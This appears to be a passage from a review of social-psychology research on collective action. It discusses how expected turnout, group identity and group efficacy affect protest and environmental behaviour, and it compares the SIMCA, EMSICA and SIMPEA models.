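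The positive correlation between group efficacy and collective action could be misleading in the same way, but these experiments don't show that it is. They changed the turnout participants expected, which is not the same as group efficacy. The two are connected, though. The Hong Kong students thought larger protests were more likely to succeed. *The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders* (Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments run around a German national election. Learning about the turnout at major climate demonstrations raised people's belief in the movement's efficacy but didn't change their environmental attitudes or how they intended to vote.

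A large crowd may therefore convince people both that the movement can win and that it can win without them. No single study has shown both effects. Schieferdecker and colleagues told people about past protests, while the other experiments concerned upcoming ones. News of a successful march could make someone either more or less likely to join the next one.

### Is it really free-riding?

In Universität Hamburg's *Local Protests Increase Reach* (2023), a press release on the German study, Perino points out that some people might avoid a large protest because they dislike crowds or don't want to travel on packed trains. Perino thinks free-riders also play a measurable part. They stay at home if they expect the protest to be big enough to make their point without them.

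Cantoni and colleagues suggest three explanations for the Hong Kong result. The first is free-riding: if a march needs a certain turnout to show the movement's strength, each person's attendance matters less once that turnout seems assured. The second is fear, since the students thought the government was more likely to crack down on a bigger protest. The third is reputation, because attending a small march is stronger proof of commitment than attending a huge one. The evidence for all three is suggestive, and the researchers didn't ask students whether they thought their own participation could be decisive.

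The students probably weren't calculating their chance of being decisive. They expected a crowd of roughly 140,000, and the information changed that estimate by only about 11,000, so one student's chance of deciding the outcome was tiny either way. If participative efficacy explains the result, it must be a looser feeling of being needed, which fades when people hear that many others are coming.

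Whatever explains the German result, it implies that free-riding could cancel part of a campaign's effect on turnout. Suppose a campaign makes everyone 10 percentage points more likely to attend, for any given expected turnout. If people foresee the larger crowd, each extra point of turnout they expect makes them 0.67 points less likely to attend. Attendance then rises by about 10 / (1 + 0.67) ≈ 6 points, roughly 40% less than it would without free-riding. This rough calculation assumes that people predict turnout correctly, but the Germans in the study expected more than twice the turnout that occurred.

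Universität Hamburg concludes that organizers should avoid exaggerating the expected turnout, and that several smaller local protests can bring out more people than one central event. The first conclusion follows fairly directly from the experiment, but the second is more speculative because the researchers didn't vary the number or size of protests. Local protests also shorten the journey, which could raise attendance even if nobody were free-riding.

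### When others' participation draws people in

Jarke-Neuert and colleagues discuss two other studies that found that participation spreads. González used daily attendance records to study the Chilean school protests of 2011, and found that pupils were more likely to skip school on national protest days if others in their social network did. Manacorda and Tesei compared areas of Africa with and without mobile phone coverage between 1998 and 2012. Phones increased protest only during economic downturns, and the pattern was consistent with people being more willing to protest when their neighbours do.

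These studies measured what people did, on a far larger scale than the experiments, but they don't isolate the effect of expecting a crowd. As Cantoni and colleagues point out, people also learn from a phone or a protesting classmate when and where to go, and how bad things are. The studies also concern friends and neighbours, whereas the experiments gave people a statistic about a large group of mostly anonymous participants. A person could easily be drawn to a march because three friends are going, yet be put off by the news that a third of the city is going. In Hong Kong, the statistic had a larger effect on students who expected a close friend to march, perhaps because more of them were undecided.

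The type of protest probably matters too. Cantoni and colleagues expect the belief that others will turn out to discourage people from joining long-running movements under governments that tolerate small protests, but to encourage them to join a single uprising that will either topple a dictator or fail. Where the police will attack any protest, each person is safer in a bigger crowd. In a theoretical model by Shadmehr, cited by Jarke-Neuert and colleagues, free-riding dominates when a movement has modest goals, and the need to act together dominates when it seeks to overthrow the whole system. Most climate marches in democracies are closer to the first case in both accounts, because they are lawful events in a long campaign for policy changes.

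### Is participative efficacy an illusion in a large crowd?

If one marcher among 100,000 can't make a difference, participative efficacy is a mistaken belief, and a movement that relies on it relies on its members misjudging their influence. One reply is that a somewhat larger crowd can have somewhat more influence, because protests don't usually succeed or fail at a single threshold. The best evidence that Jarke-Neuert and colleagues cite is a study by Madestam and colleagues of the American Tea Party protests of 15 April 2009. Rain kept people away in some places regardless of their politics, which allowed a fair comparison. Where the weather was good, support for the movement's positions grew, the Republicans won more votes in the 2010 elections, and members of Congress responded to large protests in their districts by voting more conservatively.

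When results are graded, each marcher has some effect, but it can still be small. Suppose 100,000 marchers together raise the chance of a new law by 10 percentage points. On average, each marcher raises it by one in a million. Someone who would personally gain 1,000 from the law then has an expected gain of 0.001 from marching, far too little to make up for a loss of 1 in time and effort. The calculation is similar when success depends on an uncertain threshold, because a small chance of being decisive is worth the same on average as a small certain contribution.

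The answer changes if the marcher cares about other people. If the law is worth 1 to each of 50 million people, and one marcher raises its chance of passing by one in a million, the marcher's expected contribution is 50. Someone can therefore be right to believe that taking part is worthwhile, even if it barely changes the chance of success. The argument for staying at home depends on selfishness as well as on the size of the crowd. There is some evidence that concern for others matters in practice. Cantoni and colleagues found that more altruistic and cooperative students were more likely to march than others with the same political views and the same expectations about turnout. But that is a correlation, and few people can have done the calculation above.

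Another reply is that large movements consist largely of small groups, in which one person's work is easy to see. If nobody else in a local climate initiative can keep the accounts, the treasurer is right to believe that their work makes a difference to the initiative, but it may have no noticeable effect on the climate. Visible tasks do not eliminate free-riding either. Knocking on doors is concrete work, but the canvassers did less of it when they learned that others would do more.

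A third possibility is that people take part because they feel they ought to, whatever the result. A politicized identity brings this sense of obligation, and climate protesters reported feeling a moral duty to act in surveys that Jarke-Neuert and colleagues cite. When Cantoni and colleagues asked 59 people why they had joined the 2017 march in Hong Kong, 28 said they believed it would produce political change, and 27 said that being politically active was an important part of their identity. Obligation could also explain why the Israeli activists described earlier kept going with so little hope of success.

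Duty can't be the whole explanation, however, because expected turnout made a difference in both protest experiments. The effect became smaller when Cantoni and colleagues left out the students who had firmly planned to march, so some of those students must have changed their minds. A firm plan isn't the same as a felt duty, but someone who felt strictly bound to march would presumably have had a firm plan to do so.

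Identity may even give people a reason to avoid large protests. If someone marches partly to show that they are a committed democrat, joining a small march is better proof than joining a large one. Some students learned that fewer people planned to march than they had thought. Those who then marched had more strongly anti-authoritarian friends than the marchers who received no information, which is consistent with this explanation, but the comparison is between only 18 people and 11.

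## Does belonging make people believe the group can succeed, or the reverse?

Someone who joins a campaign against a new gas terminal may, a year later, be both a devoted member and sure that the campaign will win. In SIMCA, the devotion explains the confidence, because people who feel part of a group draw strength from it. But they may have joined because the campaign already looked likely to win, and only later begun to think of its members as "us". Their questionnaire answers at the end of the year could be the same in either case.

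### Groups that form around a shared reaction

Thomas, Mavor and McGarty (2012), in *Social identities facilitate and encapsulate action-relevant constructs*, tested SIMCA against the encapsulation model of social identity in collective action (EMSICA), which they had proposed three years earlier. EMSICA starts before the group exists. A person hears about an injustice, feels outraged, and believes that like-minded people could put it right together. People who share these reactions begin to see themselves as a group. Being a member then means being outraged and believing that something can be done, so the new identity "encapsulates" both reactions. In the strictest version of the model, outrage and group efficacy affect action only through this identity.

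Both sides accept that influence can run in either direction. Van Zomeren and colleagues expected from the start that researchers would also find influence running against SIMCA's arrows. Thomas and colleagues think that belonging produces outrage and confidence in some situations and results from them in others. Becker and Tausch (2015), in *A dynamic model of engagement in normative and non-normative collective action*, add that protesting itself changes activists' emotions, identities and expectations of success, which then affect whether they carry on.

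To compare the models, Thomas and colleagues surveyed 305 people in Australia at a university and at places such as bus stations and an airport. Participants read about Water for Life, a United Nations campaign for safe drinking water, and ticked a box to say whether they supported its aims. They then rated their identification with its supporters, their outrage, their belief that the campaign could succeed, and their willingness to do things like sign a petition or attend a rally.

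SIMCA fitted the answers from the 305 questionnaires well. The strict version of EMSICA did not, but it fitted about as well as SIMCA once the researchers let outrage affect action directly. How important group efficacy looked depended on whether the model assumed that identity leads to efficacy, as SIMCA does, or that efficacy leads to identity, as EMSICA does. In SIMCA, efficacy had only a small effect on people's intentions, and the indirect effect of identity through efficacy was 0.05, with a plausible range that included zero. In EMSICA, the indirect effect of efficacy through identity was 0.29, with a range from 0.22 to 0.38.

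Thomas and colleagues point out that many participants were probably hearing of the campaign for the first time. Their identities may have been forming as they filled in the questionnaire, which could have favoured EMSICA.

### Why a good fit cannot settle the direction

SIMCA fits these answers well, but this does not show whether identity leads to efficacy or the reverse, and neither did its fit to the pooled 2008 data. The fit of the revised EMSICA does not show this either. The revised EMSICA has no arrow from efficacy to action, so it implies that among people who are equally outraged and identify equally strongly with the group, those more confident that the group can succeed are no more willing to act. That prediction stays the same if the arrow between identity and efficacy is reversed, so better data of the same kind would not settle the direction.

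The pooled 2008 data count against EMSICA's claim that efficacy works only through identity. With identification and injustice held constant, efficacy still predicted action with a coefficient of 0.28, where EMSICA implies something close to zero. Thomas and colleagues can reasonably reply that many of the pooled studies measured identification with a social category, such as women, which need not include any belief about winning. They could also add a direct link from efficacy to action, but the model would then contain every possible link and fit any data perfectly.

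### What happens when researchers change one of them

The best direct evidence against SIMCA's claim that identity increases efficacy comes partly from two of SIMCA's three authors. In *Does group efficacy increase group identification?*, van Zomeren, Leach and Spears (2010) noted that identification and group efficacy are correlated in surveys, but that experiments had not shown identification causing group efficacy. In their own experiment, raising group efficacy increased identification. They suggest that believing in the group's power "puts individuals' identity into action", and they think this direction may explain the correlation better than SIMCA's does.

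The earlier failures are weaker evidence than they seem. In the 2008 analysis, the path from identity to efficacy was 0.19. If that is the true effect, an experiment that raises identification by half a standard deviation should raise efficacy by only about 0.1 standard deviations. Researchers would need roughly 1,700 people in each condition, far more than most laboratory experiments have, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. A single positive result in the other direction also needs to be replicated.

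Experimental evidence also supports EMSICA's account of grievance. Thomas and colleagues describe an earlier study in which two of them, before a discussion designed to form a group, told some participants that outrage was a desirable response. Those participants later identified more strongly with the group.

### Power from acting together

Research on crowds suggests how belonging could produce confidence. In *The intergroup dynamics of collective empowerment*, Drury and Reicher (1999) argued that a feeling of power is both a precondition for acting together and a result of it. They objected that then-recent theories treated it only as a precondition.

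In a later study, *Explaining enduring empowerment*, Drury and Reicher (2005) compared an occupation by anti-roads protesters with a mass eviction. They concluded that people feel empowered when they understand their own action as expressing their social identity, which the paper calls "collective self-objectification". For example, campaigners who believe that a piece of land belongs to the community briefly make that belief true by occupying it. Drury and Reicher found that the feeling of empowerment could not be reduced to the experience of success.

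In *The phenomenology of empowerment in collective action*, Drury, Cocking and colleagues asked 37 activists to explain experiences that had made them feel powerful or powerless. Along with collective self-objectification, the most prominent explanations were unity and support. People who see those around them as "us" can expect their help, so they may attempt things they would not try alone.

This evidence comes from observation and activists' own explanations, so it is better for suggesting a mechanism than for measuring its strength. People who went to one demonstration, felt powerless and never returned are also less likely to appear in a sample of activists. If the account is right, though, SIMCA and EMSICA are both incomplete, because neither includes a path from action back to its causes. Belonging may make people confident mainly by getting them to act together. Feeling powerful in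 a crowd is also not quite the same as believing that the group will reach its goal.

### Turning to groups for control

Fritsche, Stollberg and their colleagues offer another explanation in their theory of group-based control. One person can do almost nothing about climate change, and feeling powerless is unpleasant. According to the theory, this feeling leads people to turn to groups that seem able to act. By thinking of themselves as "we", they recover some of the control they lack as individuals. In this theory, influence runs in both directions, since a group's apparent power attracts people and belonging then makes them feel more capable.

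A 2015 experiment by Hornsey and colleagues fits the idea that threat makes people look for control. According to *Increasing climate efficacy is not a surefire means to promoting climate commitment* (2021), which reviews this research, participants who read a more threatening message about climate change expressed more group efficacy than those who read a milder one, but their belief in their individual efficacy did not differ. This is slightly worrying because a frightening message is no evidence that the group has become more capable, so some of the confidence that surveys record may be a way of coping.

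Jugert, Greenaway and colleagues (2016), in *Collective efficacy increases pro-environmental intentions through increasing self-efficacy*, studied how people gain a sense of personal control from their group. In four experiments in Germany and Australia, they changed participants' group efficacy and measured their intentions to act in environmentally friendly ways. In one experiment, participants read about young people working together to promote low-carbon transport. Some read that these initiatives had increased the use of electric vehicles in Germany, and others read that they had not. Those who read about success had higher group and personal efficacy.

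Across the experiments, group efficacy raised intentions by raising personal efficacy, and it had no effect when personal efficacy didn't change. People who came to believe "we can" also came to believe "I can", and then intended to do more. This resembles the finding that people act when they think their own part counts, although feeling capable is not the same as believing that one's part makes a difference to the group.

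The experiment on electric vehicles had no neutral condition, so news of failure may have discouraged people more than news of success encouraged them. The last step, from personal efficacy to intentions, is also less certain than the first, because Jugert and colleagues assigned the texts at random but could not do the same with personal efficacy. Its link with intentions could have other causes.

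In a master's thesis, *Exploring the Role of Collective Efficacy, Self-Efficacy, and Group Identification* (Dittrich, 2021), 138 people read invented newspaper articles about groups that either succeeded or failed in organizing flood protection. The articles changed group efficacy, but the experiment found no evidence that they changed personal efficacy or intentions to prepare for climate change. Within the same sample, people with more group efficacy also had more personal efficacy, and those with more personal efficacy intended to do more. These correlations suggested the same chain that Jugert and colleagues had found, but the experiment did not confirm it. With about 70 people in each condition, the study could reliably detect only effects of at least about half a standard deviation, so it is weak evidence against the chain.

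### What repeated surveys found

Thomas, Zubielevitch and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the Social Identity Model of Collective Action Longitudinally*, used a nationally representative survey that questioned the same people more than once. They analysed 2,574 members of disadvantaged groups and 13,367 members of advantaged groups. Identification predicted later increases in felt injustice, group efficacy and support for collective action, the order SIMCA proposes. The results were largely the same in both kinds of group.

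However, efficacy did not help to explain how identification led to later support, although perceived injustice did. Identification seems to have made people more confident that the group could succeed, but that confidence does not seem to have made them more supportive. The outcome measured was support for collective action, which is less demanding than taking part.

These results are the best evidence for SIMCA's claim that identification increases group efficacy, but they don't rule out the reverse. Repeated surveys can also mislead researchers about which came first. The usual method, a cross-lagged panel model, predicts people's efficacy in a later survey from both their efficacy and their identification in an earlier one. If including identification improves the prediction, researchers conclude that identification came first.

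Suppose that identification actually has no effect on efficacy, while efficacy raises identification, so that the two correlate at 0.5 in any year. Suppose also that people's true efficacy correlates at 0.8 from one year to the next, and that their answers correlate at 0.8 with what they really believe. The researcher, who sees only the answers, then finds three correlations:

- Efficacy answers this year and next year: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51
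- Identification and efficacy answers this year: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40
- Identification this year and efficacy answers next year: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32

The coefficient from identification to later efficacy is therefore:

(0.32 − 0.51 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.40²) ≈ 0.14

In a survey of thousands, 0.14 would look like solid evidence that identification comes first, even though we assumed that identification has no effect. The error arises because identification helps predict the part of true efficacy that the imperfect answers miss. Researchers can correct for imperfect measurement, but lasting differences between people, such as a generally hopeful outlook, create similar problems. Surveys a year apart will also miss the sequence if a good meeting raises both identification and efficacy within days. *Can Cross-Lagged Panel Modeling Be Relied on to Establish Cross-Lagged Effects* (Muthén and Asparouhov,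 2024) examines this situation, in which two things affect each other at about the same time.

A smaller repeated survey suggests that identity can also change what people count as success. Blackwood and Louis (2012), in *If it matters for the group then it matters to me*, followed activists who opposed the Iraq war. At first, those who identified more strongly as activists had stronger intentions to protest, partly because they thought protest was more effective. After the movement failed to get the troops withdrawn, the strong identifiers placed less importance on influencing government decisions. People who judge a movement by other results can still believe it is effective after a defeat, and a questionnaire that asks only about changing policy would not detect that belief.

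### Believing in the group and believing in the tactic

A person can trust a group but think its next march is pointless. Lucarini and colleagues measured these beliefs separately in two one-off surveys from 2012. One covered 587 students at a public university in Chile during large protests over education, and the other covered 438 people in Italy during a period of austerity. Both used convenience samples and measured intentions to act.

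The table shows how much each belief contributed to the link between a politicized identity and people's intentions. The figures are standardized, and a dash means no reliable effect. The questions on confrontational action were mainly about violent protest.

| Belief | Lawful action, Chile | Lawful action, Italy | Confrontational action, Chile | Confrontational action, Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
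| Group efficacy | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.03 | – |
| Action efficacy of lawful protest | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.02 | – |
| Action efficacy of confrontational protest | – | – | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Belief in the group was the main route to lawful action in Chile, while both routes were tiny in Italy. Willingness to take confrontational action depended much more on thinking that such action works. That may partly reflect the wording of the survey, since one of the Italian efficacy questions was whether people would *support* illegal action if it helped Italians, which is close to a question about willingness.

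The questions about identification and efficacy also referred to different groups. In Chile, Lucarini and colleagues asked how strongly students identified with political organizations that supported student rights, but then asked what the students of public universities could achieve. In Italy, they asked about identification with organizations opposed to austerity, and then about what "we, Italians" could do. They also measured national identification in Italy, but its link with the belief that Italians could improve their country was only 0.09, compared with 0.14 for the politicized identity.

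Lucarini and colleagues also measured people's general sense of control over their own lives, which was unrelated to politicized identity in both countries. This is slight evidence against group-based control, although someone can feel in control of their own life and still feel powerless over national policy.

The surveys cannot show whether belonging leads people to believe in the group or the reverse. Lucarini and colleagues followed SIMCA in treating identity as the cause, but they acknowledge that each may influence the other. Researchers should still separate the two kinds of efficacy that they distinguish, because a study that mixes them could miss a real link between belonging and belief in the group. For example, a newspaper report can persuade someone that blockades work without giving them any tie to the organizers.

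### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would change identification and group efficacy separately in the same population. Researchers could recruit people who are worried about an issue but belong to no group working on it, and randomly assign them to four conditions. In the first, participants would meet in small groups, choose a name and talk about what they have in common, without discussing their chances of success. In the second, they would read alone about what the wider group has achieved. In the third they would do both, and in the fourth neither. The researchers would then measure identification and group efficacy several times over the following weeks, and record who turns up to a real event.

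| If the truth is that... | Raising identification | Raising group efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Only identification affects efficacy, as in SIMCA | raises efficacy | leaves identification unchanged |
| Only efficacy affects identification, as in EMSICA | leaves efficacy unchanged | raises identification |
| Each affects the other | raises efficacy | raises identification |
| Something else causes both | leaves efficacy unchanged | leaves identification unchanged |

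Belonging and belief in the group's success may also have a common cause. *From imagination to activism*, a 2024 study of environmental activism, treats identification and group efficacy as parallel results of the ability to imagine a different society. Someone who can picture a city without cars may find it easier to believe that a movement could bring it about and to feel part of that movement.

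The hardest part would be changing one belief without directly changing the other. A lively, well-run meeting makes people feel that they belong, but it also suggests that the group is competent. Researchers could vary how well the meeting goes separately from how much the members have in common. Work by Swaab and others, cited by Thomas and colleagues, provides a precedent for testing both directions. One study found that a shared identity led people to develop a shared understanding, and another found that a shared understanding led them to form a shared identity.

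### What an organizer should do first

If belonging produces confidence, an organizer with few supporters should start with regular meetings, shared meals and people who already know one another, even when the group's prospects look poor. If confidence produces belonging, the organizer should first pursue something winnable, such as a single vote on the local council, and publicize the victory, because meals and meetings would do little for a campaign that everyone thinks is hopeless.

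EMSICA suggests a slightly different first step. Many worried people don't know that others are just as angry, or that those others think something can be done, so the organizer's job is to let them find out. A public meeting could do this, or a petition that shows which neighbours have already signed.

The evidence is thin, but the order probably depends on the people involved. The repeated survey that supports SIMCA's direction covered members of broad advantaged and disadvantaged groups, who already had a group identity. People who are concerned about an issue but have no group are closer to the situation EMSICA describes. For them, showing that something can be done seems the better first step, while an organizer inside a trade union or a church can build on existing loyalty.

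The correlations suggest that any virtuous circle, in which each success brings in committed members who then become more confident, would be weak. Organizers would therefore have to keep working on both identification and confidence. The two correlated at 0.19 in the 2008 data. If each raises the other and no other factor lowers the correlation, neither effect can be larger than 0.19. An initial boost to confidence would then strengthen identification, which would raise confidence further by at most 0.19 × 0.19, or about 4% of the original boost. Even with a correlation of 0.5, the further rise would be at most 25%.

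The direction of causation also affects how well a campaign survives defeat. If members are confident because they feel they belong, a defeat may reduce their hope but leave the group intact, as seems to have happened among the most committed opponents of the Iraq war. But if they feel they belong because they expect to win, a lost vote could make them lose hope and leave.

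## How were the models adapted to environmental action?

SIMCA and EMSICA both begin with an injustice, and usually with someone to blame for it. Striking workers can blame their employer, and students facing higher fees can blame the government. Climate change doesn't fit this pattern well. Brosch (2025) points out in *From individual to collective climate emotions and actions* that most people can be seen as both perpetrators and victims, because they add to the warming and also suffer from it. Many future victims haven't been born, so they can't organize. Much of the damage comes from ordinary activities such as heating and driving, which people can change without confronting anyone.

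*Psychological Determinants of Collective Action for Climate Justice* extends SIMCA to people who act in solidarity with others, but the model still requires a disadvantaged group and doesn't explain why anyone would take the bus for the sake of the climate. *A social identity model of pro-environmental action (SIMPEA)* (Fritsche, Barth and colleagues, 2018) proposes a model that covers both protest and private conduct. It starts from a shared threat, with or without a conflict between groups.

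### A drought forecast, step by step

Suppose a student hears that her region should expect a third dry summer. In SIMPEA, the drought is the environmental crisis, and her interpretation of the forecast is her *appraisal*. She cannot tell on her own whether three dry summers are bad luck or part of a global trend, so she relies on her groups' interpretations. *We need climate change mitigation and climate change mitigation needs the ‘We’* (Masson and Fritsche, 2021) describes an experiment in which thinking about their political identity made conservatives, but not liberals, less likely to accept that humans cause climate change. The student's groups also affect whom she worries about, perhaps local farmers, people her own age or future generations.

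The appraisal leads to emotions and motives. She may fear for herself, feel guilty about her country's emissions, and feel helpless because her own water use makes no difference. The guilt is a group emotion because she feels it as a citizen, not for anything she did herself.

These feelings then affect three things that drive action: how strongly she identifies with a group, what she thinks its norms and goals are, and whether she believes it can succeed. Guilt, for example, may lead a group to adopt the goal of repairing the damage. Helplessness makes her more likely to think as a group member, as in the theory of group-based control.

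Suppose a student feels close to the other students at her university, thinks most of them want it to stop wasting water and energy, and believes they could make it stop. She joins their campaign and also starts taking shorter showers. In SIMPEA, both count as collective action if she does them as a member of that group. For Masson and Fritsche, the person's mindset makes an action collective, whether it is public or private.

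Finally, after a few months in the campaign, she is more likely to hear the next forecast as a sign of climate change and as a problem for "us", which starts the process again with stronger feelings.

If the student is just as attached to her fellow students but thinks they find climate campaigns embarrassing, her attachment should make her less likely to join. In SIMCA, by contrast, identification always encourages action, because the model concerns groups that already have something to fight for.

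### Norms decide what identification does

A group's norms are what its members approve of and what they typically do. SIMCA includes them only as one reason why committed members of a protest group protest. SIMPEA applies to any group, so researchers have to find out what each group's norms are.

*“Wir” macht den Unterschied* ("'We' makes the difference"), a lecture by Fritsche (2020), describes an experiment with about 170 participants that illustrates this. The researchers asked some participants to list things that they and most other people under 30 often or rarely do, and are good or bad at. Others answered the same questions about themselves as individuals. Thinking about their generation increased the study's measure of environmental action, but only when green norms were associated with being under 30. The coefficient was 0.36 with that association and −0.06, effectively zero, without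 it.

Norms should also matter more to people who care about the group. Fielding and Hornsey (2016), in *A Social Identity Analysis of Climate Change and Environmental Attitudes and Behaviors*, cite research finding that the part of identification that makes people follow a group's norms about cutting carbon emissions is how important and satisfying they find the group.

People rarely mention norms when they explain such behaviour. In another study that Fritsche described in the lecture, researchers asked 9 experts and 33 laypeople what makes people accept electric cars. They named factors such as price, range and the lack of infrastructure, but nobody spontaneously mentioned norms or group efficacy. This may help explain why campaigns so often appeal to personal costs and benefits, though it is not evidence that norms matter.

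### Guilt, anger and fear

SIMPEA has no separate component for the sense of injustice, which is one of SIMCA's three motives. Instead, anger at whoever is responsible is one of several emotions that can follow from the appraisal.

Some experiments support giving anger a smaller role. Brosch describes one in which Germans who learned about environmental damage caused by humans felt more guilt, shame, anger and sadness, and were more likely to sign an environmental petition. Guilt and shame helped to explain who signed, but anger did not. Signing a petition is real behaviour, though it takes little effort. In an American experiment, a fictional text designed to make people feel guilty increased support for climate policies, but one designed to make them angry did not.

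Injustice may still matter. Signing a petition and supporting a policy are both mild ways of repairing damage, whereas Brosch suggests that anger mainly motivates protest against the existing order. In one study, people who identified strongly with a marginalized group that suffers more than its share of pollution were angrier about environmental injustice, and this anger was linked to their intentions to take collective action. SIMCA may therefore be the better model for people who live next to a refinery, while SIMPEA is more useful where many people share the blame.

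Unlike guilt or anger, threat seems to strengthen whatever norms a group already has. In experiments that Masson and Fritsche review, researchers reminded students of the dangers of climate change and told them what most other students thought of radical left-wing action. The reminder increased support for such action if the majority approved of it and reduced support if the majority did not. These studies measured support rather than participation, but they are good evidence for the model because it predicted opposite effects in the two conditions.

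Masson and Fritsche conclude that threat will motivate people to protect the climate when they see doing so as normal for their group. But threat can just as easily strengthen other norms. Shanaah, Fritsche and Osmundsen (2024) list earlier studies in which reminding Europeans or North Americans of climate change increased ethnocentrism, authoritarianism and racism. A frightening drought forecast could make the student campaign harder for a water-saving plan, or make her more hostile to climate refugees.

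### Which "we"?

The student belongs to many groups, and SIMPEA doesn't specify which one will matter. The largest body of evidence comes from *Climate change action as a project of identity* (Vesely, Masson and colleagues, 2021), which reports eight meta-analyses covering 188 articles and 414,282 participants. These averaged the correlations between several kinds of identity and climate-friendly intentions and behaviour, including saving energy, eating less meat, donating and activism.

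| Kind of identity | Intentions | Behaviour | Number of studies (intentions, behaviour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing oneself as someone who acts in environmentally friendly ways | 0.62 | 0.56 | 70, 64 |
| Feeling connected to nature | 0.44 | 0.52 | 29, 54 |
| Identifying with a pro-environmental group | 0.48 | 0.51 | 8, 11 |
| Identifying with a group that has no clear link to the environment | 0.30 | 0.15 | 47, 51 |
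| Feeling connected to a place | 0.18 | 0.32 | 15, 16 |

As SIMPEA would predict, identification shares about 26% of its variation with behaviour when the group is pro-environmental, but about 2% when it is neutral. Making students feel closer to their university, without changing what they think students stand for, should therefore have little effect on their environmental behaviour.

The larger figure is uncertain, since it comes from 11 studies and has a plausible range of 0.33 to 0.70. Vesely and colleagues also corrected all the correlations for measurement error, which makes them larger than those in the raw data. SIMPEA's most distinctive prediction is that stronger identification with anti-environmental groups should reduce climate action, but they found no studies of such groups.

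The highest correlations in the table are for a personal identity, such as being "a recycler", rather than a group identity. This is awkward for a theory of group behaviour, but the difference may not mean much. People who agree that they are "a recycler" are partly reporting that they recycle, so the measures of identity and behaviour overlap. The plausible ranges of the correlations for personal identity and for identification with a pro-environmental group also overlap almost completely.

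In the pooled studies of collective action, identification predicted behaviour clearly less well than it predicted intentions. In the environmental studies, identification with pro-environmental groups predicted both about equally well. Vesely and colleagues suggest that people with strong environmental identities look for ways to act on them and overcome obstacles. But most of the studies were correlational, so behaviour could also shape identity. For example, years of cycling to work could lead someone to feel like an environmentalist.

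Attachment to a place can lead people to support or oppose environmental action. Masson and Fritsche note that people who feel strongly connected to their local area may oppose a wind farm that would spoil the landscape, yet support measures to protect the area from climate change. A local initiative like those Bamberg and colleagues studied can draw on this attachment as long as its goals don't threaten the place.

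#### Environmentalists or a named organization

Hrabetz, Kraus and Gruber (2024), in *Social identity in environmental protection engagement*, surveyed 985 people in Germany who were interested in environmental protection. Of these, 704 belonged to politicized groups such as Fridays for Future, 100 to groups that mainly do practical conservation work, and 181 to no environmental group. Group members rated six statements about their ties to environmentalists in general, then the same six about their own organization. All participants reported how often they had done various activities in the past year.

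Among group members, identifying with environmentalists predicted private behavior (coefficient 0.35), undemanding collective action such as talking to people about the environment (0.27), and demanding collective action such as organizing an event or joining a protest (0.35). Identifying with one's own organization did not reliably predict any of the three when the analysis also included this broader identity.

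It would be a mistake to conclude that ties to an organization are unimportant. The two identities correlated at 0.65, although the scales measured both rather imprecisely, with reliabilities of 0.69 and 0.67 (1 would mean no measurement error). Correcting for this gives:

0.65 / √(0.69 × 0.67) ≈ 0.96

The two identities were barely distinguishable in the survey, so its results can't show which one matters. Hrabetz and colleagues offer the further explanation that many of the activities they asked about had nothing to do with a particular organization. Loyalty to Greenpeace might predict going to a Greenpeace event much better than it predicts reading about the environment.

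They then looked at how well identification with environmentalists predicted action among people in different kinds of group:

| | Undemanding collective action | Demanding collective action | Private conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of politicized groups | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Members of conservation groups | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| People in no environmental group | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

Hrabetz and colleagues emphasize that the link with demanding action was statistically significant in politicized groups but not in conservation groups. This is weak evidence of a difference, because a gap between 0.40 and 0.28 could easily be due to chance when the calculation included only 89 members of conservation groups. For undemanding action, the two kinds of group hardly differed, while people outside any group were far behind both. One explanation Hrabetz and colleagues propose is that meeting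 other members may teach people what an environmentalist is supposed to do. People who already act on their environmental identity may also be more likely to join groups.

#### Humankind

Climate change affects everyone, so humanity seems the natural group to act on it. In surveys that Masson and Fritsche review, people who identified more strongly with humanity supported climate policies more and were more willing to act. There is a little experimental evidence too. People who watched a video of a man dancing with others all over the world thought more about how climate change would affect Bangladesh than people who watched a different video.

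Humanity is a hard group to identify with. Fritsche (2024), in *It's Getting Dark, But We Will See*, notes that very large groups lack distinctiveness, since there is nobody outside humanity to compare it with. Large groups are also less likely to agree on a goal, and a group that includes both oil executives and their opponents has no obvious climate norm.

Loy and colleagues showed participants protest posters intended to make them think of themselves as part of humanity, but the posters changed neither their global identity nor their intentions. Fritsche blames the content, because some posters carried the complaint that "we" treat the earth as if we had a second one, which suggests that neglecting the environment is normal human behaviour. This explanation is plausible, but he offered it after the fact. Because the posters didn't change participants' global identity, the experiment can't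 show whether a stronger one would have made them more willing to act.

Fritsche thinks nations and generations are more promising because people are used to seeing them as political actors. These groups may also help with the problem of people not yet born. A retired person who identifies with their country can see its young people as part of the same "we", and so see harm to them decades from now as harm to the group. Masson and Fritsche warn that appeals to a generation could have the opposite effect if older people feel accused and withdraw. They suggest emphasizing the generation and the nation together.

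### Could the evidence count against SIMPEA?

SIMPEA is so broad that it is hard to refute. SIMCA at least gave van Zomeren and colleagues one prediction to check, because it has no arrow between injustice and group efficacy. In SIMPEA, the appraisal influences identification, norms and efficacy through emotions, and these three influence both action and later appraisals, so almost any correlation between two parts of the model is compatible with it. If a study finds that identification doesn't predict action, a defender can say that the group had the wrong norms or that its members thought it was powerless.

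*Promoting collective precycling behavior* (Wenzel, 2024) describes a field experiment in Berlin that tested a four-week programme, based on SIMPEA, to help households avoid packaging waste. The study randomly assigned 132 people from 96 households to one of two versions of the programme or to a waiting list. Participants reported making more effort to avoid waste, but the programme didn't cause the overall increase. The more social version, however, strengthened identification with the new community and increased the reuse of packaging.

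Wenzel predicted that identification, norms and group efficacy would each be associated with avoiding waste, but only group efficacy was. This counts against the model, at least in the form researchers usually test. The result might be explained by the community being only a few weeks old and meeting online, or by the sample being too small to detect modest effects. Both explanations are reasonable, but if researchers can always excuse a failed prediction this way, successful predictions are weaker evidence for the model.

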